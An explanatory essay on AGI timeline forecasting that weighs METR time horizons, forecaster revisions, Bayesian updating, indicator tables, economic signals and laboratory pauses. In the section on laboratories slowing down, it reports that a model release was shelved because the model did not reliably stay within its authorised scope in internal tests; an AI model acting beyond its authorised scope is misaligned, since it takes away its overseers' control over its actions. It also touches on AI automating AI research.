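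Opinion then turned again, toward earlier dates. Among the forecasters in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), only Benjamin Todd moved his date earlier during 2025, but everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. In April, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November, Lifland's median for the automated researcher went from about 2030 to 2027.

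When forecasters all revise their timelines in the same direction, they are probably reacting to the same few results and to each other. Ten forecasters who shorten their timelines after one METR report provide much less evidence than ten who reach the same date independently. Mowshowitz adds that many of the November revisions were overdue, because the laboratories had already described their internal pace.

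### Where forecasts were too slow or too fast

FRI's panel underestimated how fast METR's time horizons would grow. In April and May 2026, when the record 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, the panel predicted the longest that any model would reach by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Most of the progress that the experts had expected over about eight months came within three weeks.

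Forecasters have also overestimated scores on a benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* Epoch AI considers this weak evidence of general overoptimism, because 87% of the problems had each been solved by at least one model. It also found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. Results over a year or two can therefore provide some evidence about which group has the better view of AGI.

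The best-known forecast that proved too fast is AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research in 2027. In August 2026, they estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. They also counted its prediction that China would merge its AI projects as a miss.

The dates in *AI 2027* were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing, Lifland told AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). But by publication, according to Wiblin, the writers expected a superhuman coder about a year and a half later than in the scenario.

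In November, the AI Futures Project said that AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the schedule in AI 2027. This was only one of many measures in the August comparison, so both statements could be true. But in August it was well behind most of the others. Either it changed dramatically in three months, or estimates of it are too unreliable to show whether progress is ahead of schedule.

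Surveys of experts have a different weakness, in that people tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever you ask them, according to an analysis of limited data cited by Sarma and colleagues. In 2023 the AI Impacts median was 2047, and in 2026 the FRI experts' forecast was 2050, both 24 years away. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and found none of them especially reliable.

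### Is heavy investment itself a forecast?

Some people treat investment in AI as a forecast of AGI by investors who will lose money if they are wrong. Sarma and colleagues note that the most ambitious project of the 1980s AI boom, a database of common-sense knowledge called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade. Large technology companies now spend more than that every day.

The companies that spend the most also make some of the boldest predictions. In March 2025, Anthropic predicted that powerful AI would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of laboratory leaders' predictions. A bold prediction helps a laboratory raise money, and the money then makes the prediction look more credible, so the investment is not independent evidence for the prediction.

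Companies may also invest because they fear their rivals. Suppose a company will lose $50 billion on its data centres if AGI doesn't arrive, but $1 trillion of its existing business if AGI arrives and only a rival is ready. Building is worthwhile if

p × 1,000 > (1 − p) × 50

where p is the probability of AGI. This holds for any p above 4.8%, so the company could build everything it has planned while believing that AGI almost certainly won't come. It might also expect ordinary cloud customers to pay for the data centres, in which case the investment implies nothing about AGI at all.

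Investment and forecasts don't reliably move together. Spending on data centres grew rapidly through 2025, while the Metaculus date for AGI moved 28 months further away. The spending is good evidence that companies expect demand for AI to grow, but much weaker evidence of when AGI will arrive. It does make fast progress more likely, because it pays for more compute.

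## What evidence would tell the two trajectories apart?

Evidence helps tell the fast trajectory from the slow one only if it is more likely under one than the other. Nvidia will probably release a faster chip next year either way, so that release should barely change anyone's forecast.

### How far should one result move a forecast?

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result if fast) / P(result if slow)

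The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose someone starts with even odds, then sees a test result that has a probability of 0.7 on the fast trajectory and 0.2 on the slow one. The ratio is 3.5, so the odds become 3.5 to 1 and the probability of the fast trajectory rises to 78%. Then AI shares fall sharply, which has a probability of 0.4 on the fast trajectory and 0.5 on the slow one. The odds drop to 2.8 to 1, and the probability of the fast trajectory to 74%. The drop is small because investors can panic about debt or interest rates on either trajectory.

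The absence of a result by a certain date is also evidence. If the test result had not come by its deadline, the ratio would have been 0.3 / 0.8, and the probability of the fast trajectory would have fallen from 50% to 27%. The deadline has to be fixed in advance, because otherwise someone who expects fast progress can always wait another year.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the results are independent given the trajectory, and they often aren't. METR's time horizon and the Epoch index both rely on tasks with definite answers, so a model that does well on one will probably do well on the other, even if AI is poor at tasks without them. Two independent results with a ratio of 3.5 each would raise a probability of 50% to 92%. If the second result largely repeats the first, the probability should be closer to 78%.

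### Newman's indicators from 2025

In early 2025 Steve Newman, a programmer who writes the newsletter Second Thoughts, described a slow and a fast path to AGI in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* and listed indicators that should distinguish them. By AGI he meant AI that can cost-effectively replace people at more than 95% of economic activity, including jobs that don't exist yet. On his slow path, AI is at least as much a part of daily life by 2035 as the smartphone, but the world is not drastically different. Even on the fast path, he had trouble imagining AGI before the end of 2028 without several lucky breakthroughs. On that path, he expected major progress on many of the indicators in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026.

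Some of these predictions have clearly come true. Companies kept increasing their spending on data centres geometrically, and people now give agents long tasks and find the cost worthwhile, at least inside the laboratories. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October 2026, at list prices, up 62% from September. Researchers in a survey said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to keep their coding agents for three months. The trade was hypothetical, though, and the researchers don't pay for the AI they use.

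Newman also wanted to see sustained progress in reasoning, possibly up to superhuman scores on FrontierMath. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that the best score rose from about 10% to 25% during 2025. AI has since saturated the hardest tier, and *AI #196* (Mowshowitz) reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

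Another indicator was a larger model that improved on many fronts at once, which Newman hoped to see, preferably before the end of 2025. Bengio and colleagues wrote that year that the gains had come largely without larger training runs. Claude Mythos, which came from a much larger run, probably qualifies, but Anthropic did not release it until 2026.

Other predictions have not come true. AI still hasn't become a flexible worker that most businesses can take on like a new hire, and neither year brought a widely accepted solution to continual learning. Newman also expected laboratories on the fast path to extend their training methods to tasks without clear right answers. METR's staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful, which counts against this. But OpenAI's agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analytical ones between August and October, compared with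 43% for building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. One would expect the reverse if tasks without clear right answers were always harder. The communication tasks may have been shorter, or it may be easier to write a summary that satisfies a colleague than a program that passes its tests.

The rest are hard to score. Newman asked for at least one breakthrough a year as important as the first reasoning models, but nobody has a scale for measuring breakthroughs. He also asked for models that resist attempts to trick them, but he didn't say how well they should resist, and attackers improve too. He thought the most important question was how much AI speeds up AI research, and doubted that outsiders would get to see the answer. METR did get to see it at Anthropic, but the public still can't check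 most of the evidence.

Progress has fallen short of the fast path by Newman's own rule, because several indicators that should have come true by now haven't. Some of those that have come true are weak evidence. The saturation of FrontierMath, for example, barely favours either path, because reasoning models also score ever higher on it in his slow path.

Two results favour the fast trajectory. On the slow trajectory, problems that take people more than a few hours are especially hard for AI, but the best models now finish tasks that take people a week. The slow trajectory also has AI only doubling the speed of researchers' work. If Cotra is right that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast, that part of it is already wrong.

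### Eight indicators for 2027 and 2028

The thresholds in this table are judgments, set between what the two trajectories would lead one to expect.

| Indicator | Fast trajectory | Slow trajectory | Threshold | Who publishes it | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long tasks at 80% reliability | About 130 hours by the end of 2027 | About 13 hours | 40 hours by the end of 2027 | METR | Tasks are tidier than real work |
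| Judgment tasks | Researchers use evaluations that AI designed | Designs remain useless | Staff find a quarter of the designs useful by mid-2028 | METR | Depends on a few people's opinions |
| Real workplace tasks of 4 to 8 hours | About 87% success by the end of 2027 | About 50% | 70% by the end of 2027 | OpenAI | Researchers change what they delegate |
| Professional assignments (GDPx) | AI completes most of them | AI completes fewer than a quarter | 50% by mid-2028 | SemiAnalysis | Laboratories can train for the test |
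| Research acceleration | The speed-up keeps growing | It stays near twofold or shrinks | Threefold by mid-2028 | METR and Anthropic | Outsiders can't see most of the evidence |
| Cost of research gains | AI is cheaper than people even for large gains | AI is cheaper only for small ones | $30,000 by the end of 2027 | METR | Covers one project |
| Progress per unit of compute | Compute needed for a given error falls more than tenfold a year | It falls two- or threefold | Sixfold a year, two years running | OpenAI, in part | Leaves out reinforcement learning |
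| Unaided learning on the job | Agents improve over weeks of work | Agents repeat their mistakes | Error rate halves over 100 similar tasks by the end of 2028 | Nobody regularly | Later tasks may simply be easier |

The first threshold starts from the 80% horizon of about four hours that Naam reads off METR's chart for Claude Mythos Preview. Over the roughly 20 months from spring 2026 to the end of 2027, that horizon would grow to 128 hours if it doubled every four months, or 13 hours if it doubled once a year. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 40 hours, or one working week.

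A tenfold gap between the predictions leaves room for large errors. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Dividing the fast prediction by 2.3 still gives 56 hours, and multiplying the slow one by 2.3 gives only 29, so the threshold would still separate them. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which remains untested.

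A horizon somewhat below 40 hours wouldn't show a plateau. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post with a median forecast of AGI within three years, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027 from about tenfold a year, once reinforcement learning uses a sizable share of laboratories' compute. A return to the older rate of threefold a year would give a horizon of 25 hours at the end of 2027. This slowdown would be weak evidence for the slow trajectory, because someone who expects AGI soon predicted it.

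A stricter reliability standard would suit employers better, but it is hard to measure. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

For workplace tasks, the fast prediction extends OpenAI's figures. The success rate rose from 13% to 35% between March and October, so the odds of success grew 3.6-fold in seven months. If the odds kept growing at that rate for another 14 months, to the end of 2027, the success rate would reach about 87%. If the odds only doubled over that time, it would reach 52%. The threshold of 70% is slightly below the midpoint because some requests are impossible for anyone to complete.

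METR's judgment tasks are the newest of these measures. Sayash Kapoor, who expects AI to spread slowly, welcomed them but said that a fuller understanding needs much more work, according to Newsroom America. A result on these tasks could still be more informative than another doubling of the time horizon, because continued progress on tasks that a computer can check is consistent with both trajectories.

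### A one-off jump or a steeper climb?

METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic includes Claude Mythos. Toby Ord points out that larger training runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability, and that after allowing for one at Mythos, Anthropic's test scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic didn't redact. Rodriguez reports both arguments in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the research feedback loop).

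Future models could settle the argument about the scores. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) gives the recent trend in Anthropic's index as 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the old rate, Ord's reading implies about 21 points a year. After a year of new models, the two predictions would be eight points apart. That gap should be noticeable, since different versions of what seems to be the same model have differed by less than two points. dprkay redrew the chart in several ways and expects something in between, with a substantial jump at Mythos followed by a moderately steeper climb.

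Another report of a twofold speed-up would add little. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic said in its latest share-sale filing that it had now crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, partly because of what it expects from its next models. The table uses threefold because that is the top of METR's current range, so a speed-up that large would be hard to explain as a better measurement of the same speed. It would be even stronger evidence if Anthropic's staff and compute had not also grown faster, since a self-sustaining loop shouldn't need ever larger inputs.

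### Research costs, compute and learning

METR's cost measure, the "expenditure horizon", is the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value only below that budget. On the NanoGPT speedrun, six models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300, according to The Decoder. The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI's ideas could in principle go into the project, but that many weren't very original.

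A rise to $30,000 would mean AI could compete with people on research that takes a few weeks. But falling prices alone can raise the figure, because an agent that costs half as much to run can make twice as many attempts on the same budget. Repeating the measurement at constant AI prices would show how much of the rise came from better ideas.

Measuring progress per unit of compute requires a measure of error. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its models after pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text, has improved over time, and has called on other laboratories to do the same. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the average error in the scaling law. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely fragments of text. If laboratories also published their training compute, others could calculate how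 quickly the compute needed for a given perplexity was falling. For the numbers to be comparable, the laboratories would have to measure perplexity on the same text and divide it into fragments in the same way.

Learning on the job has no agreed measure. Newman's newsletter essay *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (2025) points out that a teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, while Waymo's cars had logged millions of hours and were still working up to driving in snow. He writes that everything AI models do, "they do in their first hour on the job".

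This matters more as tasks get longer. When a laboratory trains a model on practice tasks, each attempt provides roughly one bit of information, which is whether it succeeded. In 160 hours of work, a person could attempt 9,600 one-minute tasks or one month-long task. Laboratories can run thousands of copies of a model at once, which makes the disadvantage of long tasks smaller than that ratio, but each attempt at a long task still costs far more to run. A model that learned during the attempt would get much more information from it.

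A fair test would give an agent the same job for several weeks, with no retraining and no corrections from people, and compare its early work with its later work. Newman's example is an agent that gets better at selling a product over 500 sales pitches. The agent could keep notes, and the ability to create and revise them is one of the breakthroughs Newman expects on the fast path. If notes produced steady improvement, an employer would have little reason to care that the model's weights hadn't changed.

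### Signs of economic failure

These indicators concern whether investors get their money back.

| Indicator | Sign of recovery | Sign of failure | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booked revenue against commitments | A year's revenue exceeds the payments due in the next | Payments due exceed revenue and cash | Suppliers may agree to delay payment |
| Cancelled capex | Hyperscalers keep to their plans | Two or more cut next year's spending | Local opposition can also stop projects |
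| Chip rental prices | Rent for a given chip falls by less than a third a year | It falls faster than that | Most rents are in private contracts |
| Refinancing | Neoclouds replace unsecured debt as it falls due | Lenders refuse even loans secured on chips in use | Interest rates affect every borrower |
| Customer renewals | Last year's customers spend more this year | They spend less | Price cuts lower spending even if use grows |

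The rent threshold comes from the price of new chips. If new chips offer 49% more performance per dollar each year, the owner of an old chip can charge only 1/1.49, or 67%, of last year's rent for the same work. If rents fell faster than that, it would suggest there were too many chips for the available customers.

Booked revenue is the most reliable of the five because auditors check it. A year of revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate would not quite cover the commitments due within a year of September, so the company needs growth or its investors' cash to pay them.

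Most of these signs are weak evidence about capability. Chip rents, for example, could collapse during a price war even if the models were excellent. Renewals are the most useful exception, provided there is data on where departing customers went. Customers who switch laboratories are evidence of competition, but those who stop paying for AI altogether probably found that it couldn't do the work.

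### Models that the public can't see

A laboratory can keep improving its models while the public sees slower progress. Suppose the time horizon of a laboratory's best internal model doubles every four months, but the delay before release grows from two months to eight over a year. In that year, the public sees only six months' worth of improvement, and the horizon of released models appears to double every eight months. Once the delay stops growing, released models improve at the old pace again but stay eight months behind.

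This makes internal results valuable, but outsiders depend on the laboratories for them. Anthropic says it is giving six METR staff access much like an employee's, though Mother Jones notes that such access is at the company's discretion.

The measurements can also lag behind the models. METR warns that its list does not cover all of the most capable models. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and the May 2026 version of the list had no time horizon for three recent models, including GPT-5.5. Several months without a new record on the chart may therefore reflect a backlog at METR rather than slower progress.

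Saturated tests cause a similar error. Rodriguez reports METR's observation that improvement in AI's mathematics scores hasn't sped up much, even though AI is now solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Someone who relied on the scores would have missed one of the clearest advances of 2026. Replacing a test before the best score passes about 80% would reduce this problem, especially if laboratories ran the old and new tests on the same models for a while.

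### When laboratories choose to slow down

Laboratories slowed parts of their work several times in 2026. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning it used to prepare its latest models for release. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in September, according to the Associated Press. Reuters reported that the company also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

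Someone who followed only OpenAI's public models would have seen GPT-6 Astra in September and then nothing better until GPT-6.2 in November, which had a weak reception. That looks rather like a plateau, but it could also reflect caution, or some of both, since the public never got to compare GPT-6.1 with the models before and after it.

Short pauses can't explain a long slowdown. If the horizon doubles every four months, a two-week pause leaves it about 8% below trend, which is too little to detect in METR's data. A three-month pause leaves it 41% below. Growth should then resume at the old rate, so the percentage shortfall stays the same, whereas on a plateau it keeps growing.

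A lasting agreement to slow down would be much harder to distinguish from a plateau. Suppose laboratories agreed to let training compute grow twofold a year instead of fivefold. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, growth in the time horizon would fall to 43% of its old rate, and a doubling that had taken four months would take more than nine. The chart would look almost the same if the laboratories had run out of money or ideas.

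Other evidence could distinguish an agreement from a technical limit. Under an agreement, the compute needed for a given perplexity could keep falling, because researchers would still be finding better methods. Laboratories that hadn't signed would also catch up with and then pass those that had, whereas a technical limit would probably stop all laboratories at about the same level. Under an agreement, resources might also visibly move to other work. OpenAI says that the time its researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, through both hiring and transfers, and some of that effort might otherwise have gone into capability.

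Perplexity could become less trustworthy if laboratories agreed to use it to limit their pace, as OpenAI has proposed. A laboratory near the limit would have reason to report a worse figure or put its effort into improvements that perplexity doesn't capture, such as reinforcement learning.

Companies also have a reason to misdescribe a delay, because investors would rather hear that a model was held back as dangerous than that it was no better than the last one. An outside evaluator who tested the withheld model could check the company's explanation, even if the results stayed private until a later release.

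When the danger is real, a pause is modest evidence for the fast trajectory, even though it lowers measured growth, because laboratories have less reason to hold back a model that can't do much. A forecaster who knows how long the pause lasted can correct for it by extending the deadlines in the table of capability indicators by the same amount.
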